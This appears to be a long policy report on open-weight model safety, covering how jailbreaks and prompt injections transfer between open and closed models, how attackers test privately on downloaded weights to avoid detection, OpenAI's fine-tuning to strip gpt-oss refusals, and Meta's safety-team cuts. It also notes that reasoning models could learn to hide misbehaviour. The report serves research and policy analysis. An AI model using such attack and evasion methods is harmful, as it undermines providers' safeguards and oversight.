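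Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) explain some of this unevenness in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each combination from 20 open-weight models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They used only harmless instructions to measure how similar the models were. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, then checked how much two models' lists overlapped.

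Attacks that were stronger on one model were more likely to work on another, and attack strength predicted this more reliably when the two models were similar. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, though attacks also transferred between some dissimilar models.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell's team made pairs of models more alike by training one on the other's answers to harmless instructions. In one case, this raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks found on the trained model then worked better on the other. This fits Zou and colleagues' suspicion that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were easy to attack because Vicuna, one of the open models they had used to find their attacks, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Angell's team did not test any closed models.

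Similar training data may matter less than the usual explanation suggests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models. They trained three models separately on each of 25 datasets, then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. They then measured how closely the attacks that worked on one model matched those that worked on another, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

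| What the two models share | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The same main training run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but separate training runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the training run | 0.779 |

Retraining a model on the same data changed which attacks worked, and switching to different data as well added far less change. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs from separate training runs. But the most effective tenth of attacks on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run, so strong attacks usually remained strong. All 150 models had the same design and safety training, so the attacks that work on them probably overlap more than they would for models from rival companies.

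### What happens on closed models

Two of the most careful studies of 2026 concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, a prompt injection is an attack on the user.

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) built attacks on a Qwen model with four billion parameters and tried the successful ones on seven other models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used attacks written by people in a contest. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model.

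| Study | Where the attacks came from | Where the researchers tried them | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B (open) | Larger Qwen models (open) | 22–36% |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B (open) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | Up to 7.7% |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B (open) | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | Under 2% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Qwen3 VL 235B (open) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 1% |
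| Dziemian and colleagues | Qwen3 VL 235B (open) | Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 0% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | All the other models, open and closed | 44–81% |

Attacks transfer much better from a well-defended model to a weakly defended one than the other way around. The last row is based on only 44 attacks, and contestants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another, which may inflate the transfer rates. But Ball and colleagues saw the same asymmetry between two open-weight models. Attacks from Llama 3.2 worked better on the less resistant Qwen 2.5 than attacks from Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2. An attack that beats strong safeguards probably exploits a weakness that many models share, whereas a crude attack can be enough to beat weak safeguards.

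*ContextualJailbreak* (2026), however, reports that jailbreaks found on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b carried over at high rates to closed models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. If attacks that work on resistant models transfer best, safety training that improves an open-weight model's refusals would also make the model more useful for developing attacks on closed ones. Nobody seems to have tested this by improving one model's refusals and measuring transfer before and after.

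Results for images are also mixed. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that images designed to jailbreak one model worked on another only if the two were highly similar. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reported that altered images caused five recent closed models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to mistake one picture for another in 66.7% of cases on average. The two findings don't contradict each other, because causing that mistake is easier than getting a model to help with a crime.

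Transfer rates depend on the kind of attack, the model it came from and what the researchers counted as success. Hofer's and Dziemian's teams tested closed models from 2025, which the developers have since replaced. On this evidence, attacks that beat weak open-weight models pose little threat to a closed developer with strong safeguards, though attacks that beat strong open-weight models pose somewhat more.

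### What closed developers lose

People who want to misuse an open-weight model rarely need to jailbreak it, because they can download a version with the safeguards removed. Jailbreaks are more useful against closed models, which are usually more capable and whose safeguards attackers can't remove. So when attackers use open-weight models to develop jailbreaks, much of the resulting harm falls on other companies and their customers.

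Practising on a downloaded model is also private. Trying hundreds of attacks on Claude gives Anthropic hundreds of chances to notice and close the account, but an attacker who tests them on a model at home first can try only the few that worked. The closed provider loses its early warning and has to spend more on filters and monitoring.

How much this matters depends on how well attackers could do without open weights. When Hofer's team attacked GPT-5 directly, by sending it requests and revising them based on its answers, they succeeded about 4.5% of the time. The attacks they had built on open models succeeded less than 1% of the time. Even on the small Qwen model, where they had the weights, the method that didn't use them succeeded about 45% of the time, compared with 24% for the method that did. For this kind of attack, open weights gave attackers little they couldn't get from an ordinary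 customer account.

### What closed developers gain

Closed developers also get research they didn't fund. Some of the alignment research that Tse and colleagues describe needs direct access to the weights, so outsiders do it on open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. They publish the results, which OpenAI and Anthropic can read.

According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, closed developers frequently adopt techniques and safeguards that others developed on open-weight models. The update gives no example or source for this, and companies rarely explain where their safeguards came from, so "frequently" is hard to check. The update also says that improvements in closed systems often inform open research.

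There is clearer evidence that the findings reach closed developers than that those developers use them. Zou's team shared its early results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. *AnchorRep* (2026) presents a defence against attacks that transfer between models. In one set of tests on an open Mistral model, the defence stopped every attack. Any developer could try it, but there is no sign yet that any has.

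In the prompt injection contest, Dziemian's team gives partner companies the full record of attacks on their own models and on the open-weight ones. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but none from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose open-weight models the contestants also attacked. These three companies can download the attacks the organisers made public, including 95 that worked on Qwen but on no closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore learn more about attacks on Qwen than the public does, and perhaps more than Alibaba, which develops it.

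If an attack on Qwen also works on a closed provider's model, the provider can add the attack to its filters and protect every customer that day, which Alibaba can't do for downloaded copies of Qwen. Angell and colleagues conclude from their experiments that developers should put more effort into safeguards outside the model, such as guard models, which users of a closed service can't switch off.

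Low transfer rates reduce this benefit as well as the risk. If no attack found on Qwen works on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic learns little about its own model from a list of such attacks. General findings, such as how models represent refusal, probably carry over better than individual attacks.

### Why the open-weight developer has less reason to pay

Suppose a company that publishes weights could fund $1 million of outside research on defences. The research would save the company $300,000 and ten other AI companies $200,000 each. Those savings total $2.3 million, more than twice the cost, but the company funding the research would lose $700,000. It may lose more if the other ten are competitors, because it would be paying to make their products safer.

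The same applies to preventing harm. Before publishing the weights, the company could check which attacks on its model also work on other companies' models and warn those companies. If this costs $200,000 and saves the others $1 million, it is worth doing overall. But none of the savings go to the company that pays for the work, so it has no financial reason to do it unless the others pay, the law requires it or its reputation depends on it.

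These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But they illustrate another reason for the limited incentives that Casper and colleagues describe, besides the ease of stripping safeguards. Unlike free riding, this reason applies even if outsiders do no work.

Outside work can replace less of the developer's own safety work when some of the benefit goes to other companies. In the earlier worked example, a developer that would supply 3.0 units of safety effort by itself cut this to 2.0 when outsiders supplied one unit. That assumed the whole unit protected the developer's own model. If 70% of the benefit goes to other companies' models, the developer in effect receives 0.3 units, so it should still supply 2.7. A developer that understands this has less reason to leave its safety work to the community and less reason to fund the community.

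A company with both open-weight and closed models keeps more of the benefit of outside research. Google can apply what outsiders learn from Gemma to Gemini, and OpenAI can use flaws they find in gpt-oss to protect ChatGPT. This may be part of why Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope and OpenAI paid for its red-teaming contest, though both companies are rich enough to pay for research that mostly helps others.

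## What safety work do open-weight developers report doing themselves?

Developers describe their safety work mainly in technical reports and model cards. A model card explains how a developer trained and tested a model and what people can use it for. These documents list the tasks a developer says it did, but seldom include how much it spent on them.

### The documents for ten popular models

As part of their survey of safety research, Casper and colleagues checked what open-weight developers report. Of the organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, they took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face as of 15 October and picked the most downloaded model from each.

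They then searched each model's documents for five safeguards that matter especially for open weights:

- choosing or filtering the training data for safety
- training that makes safeguards tamper-resistant
- tests after hostile modification
- staged release
- provenance methods, such as hidden marks in the weights, which help people trace copies and variants

They recorded how much information the documents contained about each safeguard, not how well the safeguard worked. Six of the ten mentioned safety in connection with the training data.

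| What the documents contain on training data and safety | Models |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite 3.3 (IBM) |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron Nano (NVIDIA), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) |
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE Deep (LG), GLM-4.5 (Z.AI), LLaDA-8B (a university group) |

Only OpenAI reported tests after hostile modification. None of the documents mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or provenance methods. Of the 50 possible entries for ten models and five safeguards, 43 were "no mention".

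Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. The documents for two of them, FLUX and Wan 2, briefly mentioned filtering data for safety, and those for the other four mentioned none of the five safeguards. Developers reported the least safety work for these models, even though harm from open-weight models is best documented for images.

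Casper and colleagues warn that where a safeguard gets "no mention", the developer may have used it without describing it, or there may not yet be a method that works. The second reason could well explain why nobody reported tamper-resistant training, since no such defence has lasted long in independent tests. But it can't explain the lack of tests after hostile modification, which OpenAI showed were possible, or the lack of staged releases, which need no new technique.

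The survey also left out safety work that isn't specific to open weights, such as ordinary refusal training, red-teaming and guard models. A developer with five blanks may have done a lot of this work. DeepSeek-R1 has five blanks, but Tse and colleagues cite its peer-reviewed paper as an example of good documentation practice.

A longer passage doesn't necessarily mean more effective work either. Some passages on training data describe safety examples that developers added late in training, which don't keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. OpenAI wrote more about its data filter than Google did, but OpenAI's own tests suggest its filter achieved little.

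The ten developers don't include Meta or Mistral, the two companies that have argued most prominently for outside scrutiny, so the survey can't be used to judge them. It also can't show why a developer left something out. The six developers that mentioned data and safety are all large technology companies, which can more easily afford the work, but LG, also a large technology company, did not.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

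OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss-120b, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), is the most detailed account of a developer trying to misuse its own open-weight model before release. OpenAI trained one version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. It did this because other developers mostly reported how often the released version of a model refused unsafe requests, and an attacker can remove those refusals.

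The team assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and adjusts its weights to score higher. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability.

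For biology, the team also trained the model to search the web and gave it expert material, including laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model had planted errors for it to find. For hacking, the team trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

The team compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its threshold for high capability.

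| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
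| Solving problems with unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

Training gpt-oss for hacking made little difference to its scores. Every version scored the same as o3 or lower, and none of the models completed a simulated attack on a network without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals didn't help. It failed mostly because it managed its time and tools badly. GLM-5.3's record a year later shows that this result no longer holds for open-weight models in general.

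OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. The company says this conclusion contributed to its decision to release the weights.

The comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models was cautious in one way, because the team did not train the other models for misuse and so underestimated what an attacker could get out of them. This made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little to what attackers could already do.

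However, the comparison also depended on what competitors released during testing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests, and OpenAI cites their capabilities as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. Part of the case for releasing gpt-oss therefore depended on a model from Alibaba, whose Qwen3 documents report no tests after hostile modification. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that small increases in risk can add up this way.

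The study's "worst case" also left out two kinds of training. The team did not train a version for AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because it thought gpt-oss was far from the threshold. Nor did it try further large-scale training on the biology documents that had been filtered out.

The assumption about the attacker's means is debatable too. The final training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on high-end chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $4.2 million, which a budget in the millions could cover. The attacker would still need staff, data and money for failed experiments. Lack of expertise is probably a bigger obstacle to building a similar model than the cost of computing.

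The study also gave OpenAI a rough check on its data filter. For its open-weight model, the company had reused filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. If the filter worked, o4-mini should have done better on biology, but the two models scored about the same after the same training to remove refusals. They differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it gives no sign that the filter worked. O'Brien's team got much better results by training models that differed only in their filtering.

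OpenAI did much of this work with filters, safety training methods and tests from its closed models, and it trained the misuse versions with the same system it uses for its reasoning models. A developer that publishes only open weights would need more resources for the same safety work because it would have to build more from scratch.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its method before release. They were METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. The reviewers received an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

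OpenAI did new work in response to some of these recommendations. METR asked for training data closer to an important test of laboratory protocols, and OpenAI added the protocols with planted errors. It also added a test based on protocols that experts had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

The review is a good example of outside work adding to a developer's own. METR pointed out weaknesses in the tests, and OpenAI's staff did the extra training and testing. SecureBio's role is harder to classify because it also ran four biology tests with OpenAI, which might have run similar tests alone or might have lacked the expertise.

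The review was narrow, however. METR (2025) says a recommendation was in scope only if it was relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the review. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study, but says it did not change its conclusions.

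OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's figures add up to eight. METR considers five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth only partly addressed.

In the sixth, METR had asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model has high capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. This omission is serious because OpenAI's main finding was that gpt-oss stayed below the threshold. Outsiders with enough money can repeat the hostile training now that the weights are public, but they can't check whether OpenAI applied its own standard correctly.

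### Tools for other people to use

Developers also publish tools that help other people test models or build safeguards around them.

| Tool | Developer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | Screens requests and answers for harmful content |
| Purple Llama | Meta | Collects safety tools, including Llama Guard and tests of whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks |
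| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Screens requests and answers, in one version while the main model is still writing |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | Screens for harm and checks whether an answer is supported by the documents a user supplied |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | Screens text and other kinds of content |
| NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA | Enforces a company's rules on what its AI system may do |
| Garak | NVIDIA | Scans a model for data leaks and tries jailbreaks and prompt injections on it |
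| PyRIT | Microsoft | Automates red-teaming |

NVIDIA says Garak lets security teams check models "before they ship". A tool like this counts as internal safety investment if the developer uses it to find and fix problems in its own models, as NVIDIA could with Nemotron. If NVIDIA only publishes Garak, other people have to do the testing.

When a developer builds a guard model, every company that uses it still has to install it, adapt it to its product and check that it works. Suppose a developer spends five person-years on a guard model, and 1,000 companies then spend two weeks each setting it up. Together the companies spend about 40 person-years, eight times as much as the developer. But if each company had needed six months to build its own, they would have spent 500 person-years.

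A developer that publishes a guard model invests in safety work but leaves other companies to set it up. That work falls to them mostly because the developer published the main model's weights, since a closed provider would set up the guard model itself. Having a published guard model greatly reduces the work these companies have to do.

A guard model would replace the developer's other safety work if the developer put less effort into making the main model safe because the guard model was available. Mistral is the obvious company to check, because publishing Shieldstral's weights in August 2026 fits Arthur Mensch's view that developers should supply guardrail tools for application makers to use. But Mistral has offered a moderation tool since 2024, and its newest models refused more harmful requests in an independent researcher's test than its models from late 2025 did. So there is no sign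 yet that offering such tools has led Mistral to neglect refusals.

### What changed in 2026

Developers have since begun to report some of the safeguards missing from the 2025 documents. Thinking Machines reported testing hostile modifications of Inkling before release, which only OpenAI had reported doing with its own models before. Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 had five blanks in the survey, released GLM-5.3 in stages and reported tests of its hacking ability.

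Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists four areas of safety work on the open-weight model the company released in August 2026. The first is refusing harmful requests. The second is the model's behaviour as an agent, such as asking for confirmation before an irreversible action and resisting instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. The third is privacy, and the fourth is severe risk from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

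Meta's safety report for its closed model Muse Spark covers the same three severe risks and describes how the company decided to deploy the model. Meta evidently uses one list of severe risks for both open-weight and closed models. But the same assessment is less useful for an open-weight model unless it covers modified copies.

Z.AI has also helped to write a standard that outsiders can use to judge its future releases. Tse and colleagues write in their framework that a developer's internal governance "remains the foundation" of risk management for open weights. They describe proposals for governance committees, security assessments before release and emergency plans. They add that these measures are no longer enough, because a developer's internal controls don't cover the people who modify, host or build on the model, who need their own procedures.

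The framework asks developers to judge risk from four things together: what an attacker could get the model to do after modifying it, who could use it, where people will run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The result puts a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, provided the risk is broadly acceptable even for stripped variants |
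| Yellow | Restrict access or release the model in stages, with further safeguards |
| Red | Suspend the release until a new evaluation |

Tse and colleagues also say developers must test how a model behaves after hostile fine-tuning before they release its weights. They want developers to repeat the affected tests after any major change to the training data, the training method, the model's tools or the form of release. By this standard, a developer could not rely on tests of a closed version when it later publishes the weights. That would apply to Meta's promised release of Muse Spark 1.2, though Meta has not adopted the framework.

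The framework is more demanding than most of the 2025 documents, but it only makes recommendations. It also leaves the thresholds to "holistic judgment", so two developers could put the same model in different zones. OpenAI uses almost the same word for its own decisions about capability, and METR found those decisions hard to assess from outside.

### Does any developer give the community as a reason for doing less?

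None of these documents cites expected community testing as a reason for dropping a test. Tse and colleagues come closest. They advise starting extra precautions at a lower level of capability for open-weight models, but add that outsiders may help identify threats, which could allow developers to raise that level over time.

Suppose a developer's precautions begin at a score of 60 on a test of dangerous capability for closed models and 40 for open-weight ones. If the community proves good at spotting threats, the developer might raise the open-weight threshold to 50, and a model that scores 45 would then need fewer precautions than before. In that case, the community's work would be replacing some of the developer's own. This might still be reasonable if the community's work had reduced the danger, but spotting a threat does not do that by itself.

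Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter measures for models well below the frontier, including simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry. The main reason is that such models add little risk, so expensive tests would be a poor use of money even if no outsiders were available to test the models.

In one test in OpenAI's gpt-oss model card, a user tries to make the model reveal hidden instructions from the company running it. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 83% of the time, compared with 99% for o4-mini. OpenAI writes that more research is needed to explain such gaps, and that other developers can fine-tune gpt-oss to withstand the jailbreaks they encounter. OpenAI does not give this as its reason for releasing the model with the weakness.

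Other results in the same card suggest that OpenAI did not generally do less safety work just because the weights would be public. On its standard test of harmful requests, both gpt-oss models mostly scored within two points of o4-mini, and they withstood known jailbreaks about as well. OpenAI also added tests of hostile modification because the weights would be public.

The card also describes a safety measure for the intermediate steps that gpt-oss, like other reasoning models, writes out before it answers. OpenAI chose not to train these steps to look acceptable, because a model trained that way might learn to hide its reasoning while still misbehaving. Companies can therefore monitor the steps, and researchers can study them. However, the steps may contain harmful text, so companies that build products on gpt-oss have to filter or summarise them before showing them to users.

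Some documents ask other companies to do more without suggesting that the developer can do less. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*, a page for people who want to run Meta's model, says that building it into a product "requires additional testing" with data from the intended use. This is sensible, since Meta can't know how a particular hospital or bank will use the model. Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA Along with Other Top Companies is Introducing the Open Secure AI* presents the case for combining openness with "strong safeguards" and "rigorous evaluation", but doesn't say who should provide them.

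Mistral's 2023 invitation to the community to help add guardrails to Mistral 7B comes closer to handing over safety work than anything in these documents. But a company that had dropped a test because it expected outsiders to run it would have little reason to say so in a model card, so changes in its safety staff might be better evidence.

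## Have open-weight developers cut safety teams while pointing to the community?

Meta has several times disbanded or cut teams that dealt with the harms of its products. During some of those years, it also praised outside scrutiny of its models, so critics could accuse it of leaving safety to the community.

Proving that a developer cut its safety team while pointing to the community requires evidence of four things: the developer had a safety team, the team shrank relative to the rest of the company, the developer relied on outsiders for the tasks the team used to do, and comparable developers of closed models did not shrink their own teams in the same way.

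Without those comparisons, a cut shows little. If a safety team shrinks from 50 people to 35 while the developer's AI staff shrinks from 1,000 to 900, safety's share of the staff drops from 5% to 3.9%, so general cost cutting can't explain the whole cut. But if the share at closed rivals dropped from 5% to 4% in the same years, most of the drop probably has a cause common to open and closed developers, such as a rush to release products.

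A developer's reliance on outsiders is the hardest part of the claim to establish without an internal memo as evidence. At the very least, outsiders must be able to do the work that the developer cut. They can test a model they have downloaded, but they can't review an Instagram feature that Meta hasn't launched.

### What Meta cut

| When | What Meta did | What the staff worked on | Meta's explanation |
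|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Disbanded the Responsible Innovation team | Ethics of products such as Facebook and Instagram | It remained committed to the team's goals |
| November 2023 | Split up the Responsible AI team | Preventing harm from AI | To bring the staff closer to product development |
| Spring 2025 | Began automating up to 90% of risk reviews | Mostly the privacy and integrity of product updates | To simplify decisions |
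| October 2025 | Cut about 600 jobs in its AI lab | AI research, products and infrastructure | To reduce bureaucracy |
| October 2025 | Cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation | Mostly privacy and integrity reviews | Automated reviews were more consistent |
| October 2026 | Let go the staff it had hired from Virtue AI | Security of AI models and agents | Clashing work styles |

Only the break-up of the Responsible AI team and the Virtue AI departures clearly concerned the safety of AI models.

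When Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, it said it would reassign most of the team's roughly two dozen members, who included engineers and ethics experts, according to Fortune (2022). Meta released the first Llama model five months later, so it was evidently willing to break up such teams without a community of Llama testers to rely on.

Meta's Responsible AI team is a better candidate. When Meta reorganised the team in November 2023, it had already released Llama 2 and was promoting open models. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* notes that Meta was investing heavily in open-source AI at the time to compete with OpenAI and Google. Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023) reports that most of the staff moved to the generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue working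 to prevent harm from AI.

Meta officially reassigned these people rather than dismissing them. But it had laid off some members of the team earlier in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* cites a Business Insider report that a restructuring had left the group a "shell of a team" with little autonomy.

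Moving safety staff into product groups can help or hurt. A specialist inside a product group may spot a problem earlier, but reports to a manager who wants to launch the product. Kashyap Kompella, an analyst TechTarget interviewed, saw some logic in the move because ethics specialists and engineers can learn about each other's goals and constraints, but he thought a company still needs a separate group to oversee risk and compliance.

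Meta continued its safety work after breaking up the Responsible AI team. Less than three weeks later, it published Purple Llama, its collection of safety tools, along with the guard model Llama Guard. Meta meant outside developers to use these tools, which fits its view that safety is a shared job. But Meta's own staff had to build them, and no news report quotes anyone at Meta saying that outsiders would take over the team's work.

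### Product reviews are a separate matter

The cuts of 2025 affected more people, but most of them provide little evidence about open-weight models. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) uses internal documents to describe a change in how Meta reviews product risks. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update to Instagram or WhatsApp before it could reach billions of users. Now the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements. People review a project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team requests a review.

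Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and was auditing the results. The documents show that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, warned that most product managers are not privacy experts and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises.

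In October 2025, Meta cut the staff whose work it had automated. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which relays a New York Times report, quotes a memo in which chief privacy officer Michel Protti credited automation with "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* adds that Meta merged its security and privacy function into a new regulatory compliance group.

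Software and product teams took over these reviewers' work. The open-source community could not have done it, so the loss of these jobs is not evidence that Meta left model safety to outsiders.

One former employee did cite outside scrutiny, but as a reason for more internal review. This person told Allyn and Bond that hurrying the assessments seemed almost self-defeating, because every new Meta product attracts scrutiny that "regularly finds issues the company should have taken more seriously".

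The other October cut is harder to classify. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) reports that Meta cut about 600 of several thousand positions in its superintelligence lab. The cuts affected its FAIR research group, AI products and AI infrastructure but spared the newly formed TBD Lab. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, wrote that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. The title of Nusca's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* (2025) indicates that Meta was still recruiting elsewhere in AI.

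Most of the Responsible AI staff had moved into generative AI or infrastructure two years earlier, so some of the people who lost their jobs may have worked on safety. Meta has not said how many did, so outsiders can't tell whether its safety staff shrank faster than the rest of the lab.

### What Meta promises in its frameworks

Meta first published a framework for severe AI risks in February 2025, a week before a Paris summit that an international pledge had set as its deadline. Mistral and Z.AI had also signed the pledge. In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which directly concerns model safety.

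The change log shows that Meta tightened some rules and loosened others. In the first version, a model reached the higher risk levels mainly if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Now it need only "substantially contribute" to one, so more models should qualify. But the instruction at the "critical" level changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the "high" level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta can now proceed at either level if its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

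That condition is hard for open-weight models to meet. Meta says it will assume that attackers may train an open model further, and that it will train such a model on dangerous subjects itself to estimate the model's maximum capabilities. If Meta applies this strictly, refusal training alone could not justify releasing a high-risk model's weights, because attackers can undo that training. Meta thus promises to do more safety work itself because the weights will be public, rather than letting the community's work replace its own.

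Meta briefly notes in its framework that when it publishes weights, "the broader community" can also inspect the models and assess their capabilities, which Meta believes will improve risk evaluation generally. The framework does not use this as grounds to exempt open models from any internal test.

The framework also makes a director of alignment and risk responsible for assessing models, and requires the chief AI officer to provide enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" work. Meta's superintelligence lab does have a director of safety and alignment, according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety*. But Meta gives no staff numbers or budget, so outsiders can't tell how many people it considers enough.

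The framework may also not cover the models outsiders are most likely to download. It applies to models that are likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than existing ones, or that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train. Training is usually estimated to take six calculations per parameter for each token, so a 30-billion-parameter model such as Muse Glimmer would reach that figure only after training on more than 500 trillion tokens, over ten times what Meta reported for Llama 4. Muse Glimmer probably falls outside the framework, although Meta says its safety work on the model covered the same severe risks.

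### From open to closed and back

Zuckerberg's caution in July 2025 about what Meta should open-source is evidence against the charge that developers cut safety teams while pointing to the community. He treated safety as a reason to withhold Meta's strongest models, not as a task for the community. Meta then concentrated on closed models. It may also have done so because it could charge for them, but that motive doesn't involve relying on the community either.

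Meta's switches between open and closed models also allow a rough test. If outside work was replacing Meta's own safety work, we would expect Meta to have done more when it closed its models and less when it opened them again.

| Period | Outside help Meta could expect | What substitution predicts | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to October 2025 | Falling, as Meta turned to closed models | More safety work of its own | Cut about 600 AI jobs and more than 100 risk jobs |
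| April to June 2026 | Limited, with Muse Spark closed | More | Expanded its framework and hired the Virtue AI team |
| August to October 2026 | Rising, with Muse Glimmer published | Less | Let the Virtue AI team go |

Meta's behaviour matched the prediction in 2026 but not in 2025. Three observations of one company are weak evidence, and the 2026 match depends on a single group of employees.

The start-up Virtue AI did the kind of work outsiders can take over. It built tools for automated red-teaming, guardrails that operate while a model is running, and AI governance. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reports that Meta hired three of its founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, along with other staff. An internal memo called keeping AI systems safe "foundational" as Meta built more capable agents.

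On 2 October 2026, less than two months after the release of Muse Glimmer, Meta confirmed that it was letting the Virtue AI hires go. In *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, Gold (2026) quotes a spokesman who said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" and that the lab remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

The timing fits the charge, but little other evidence does. Muse Glimmer came out less than seven weeks after news of the hiring, so Meta was probably already preparing to publish an open model when it recruited these people. Virtue AI had previously been an outside contributor, working for organisations including Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST. Meta hired outsiders, which is the opposite of handing work to them, and the arrangement then failed. A disagreement over how to work could plausibly have ended it within a few months. The charge would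 be stronger if Meta now left the posts empty and cited community red-teaming, but nobody has reported that.

### Developers that never had a large team

A record of cuts doesn't include safety work that a company never started. A developer that hires five safety specialists as it grows has cut nothing, but it may still have relied on the community if it would otherwise have hired 15.

This question applies most clearly to Mistral. The company was a few months old when it released Mistral 7B without moderation. It still had only about 20 employees at the end of 2023, so even one full-time safety researcher would have been a noticeable share of its staff. It has since built a moderation service and a guard model. In an independent test, its newest models refused more harmful requests than its models from late 2025.

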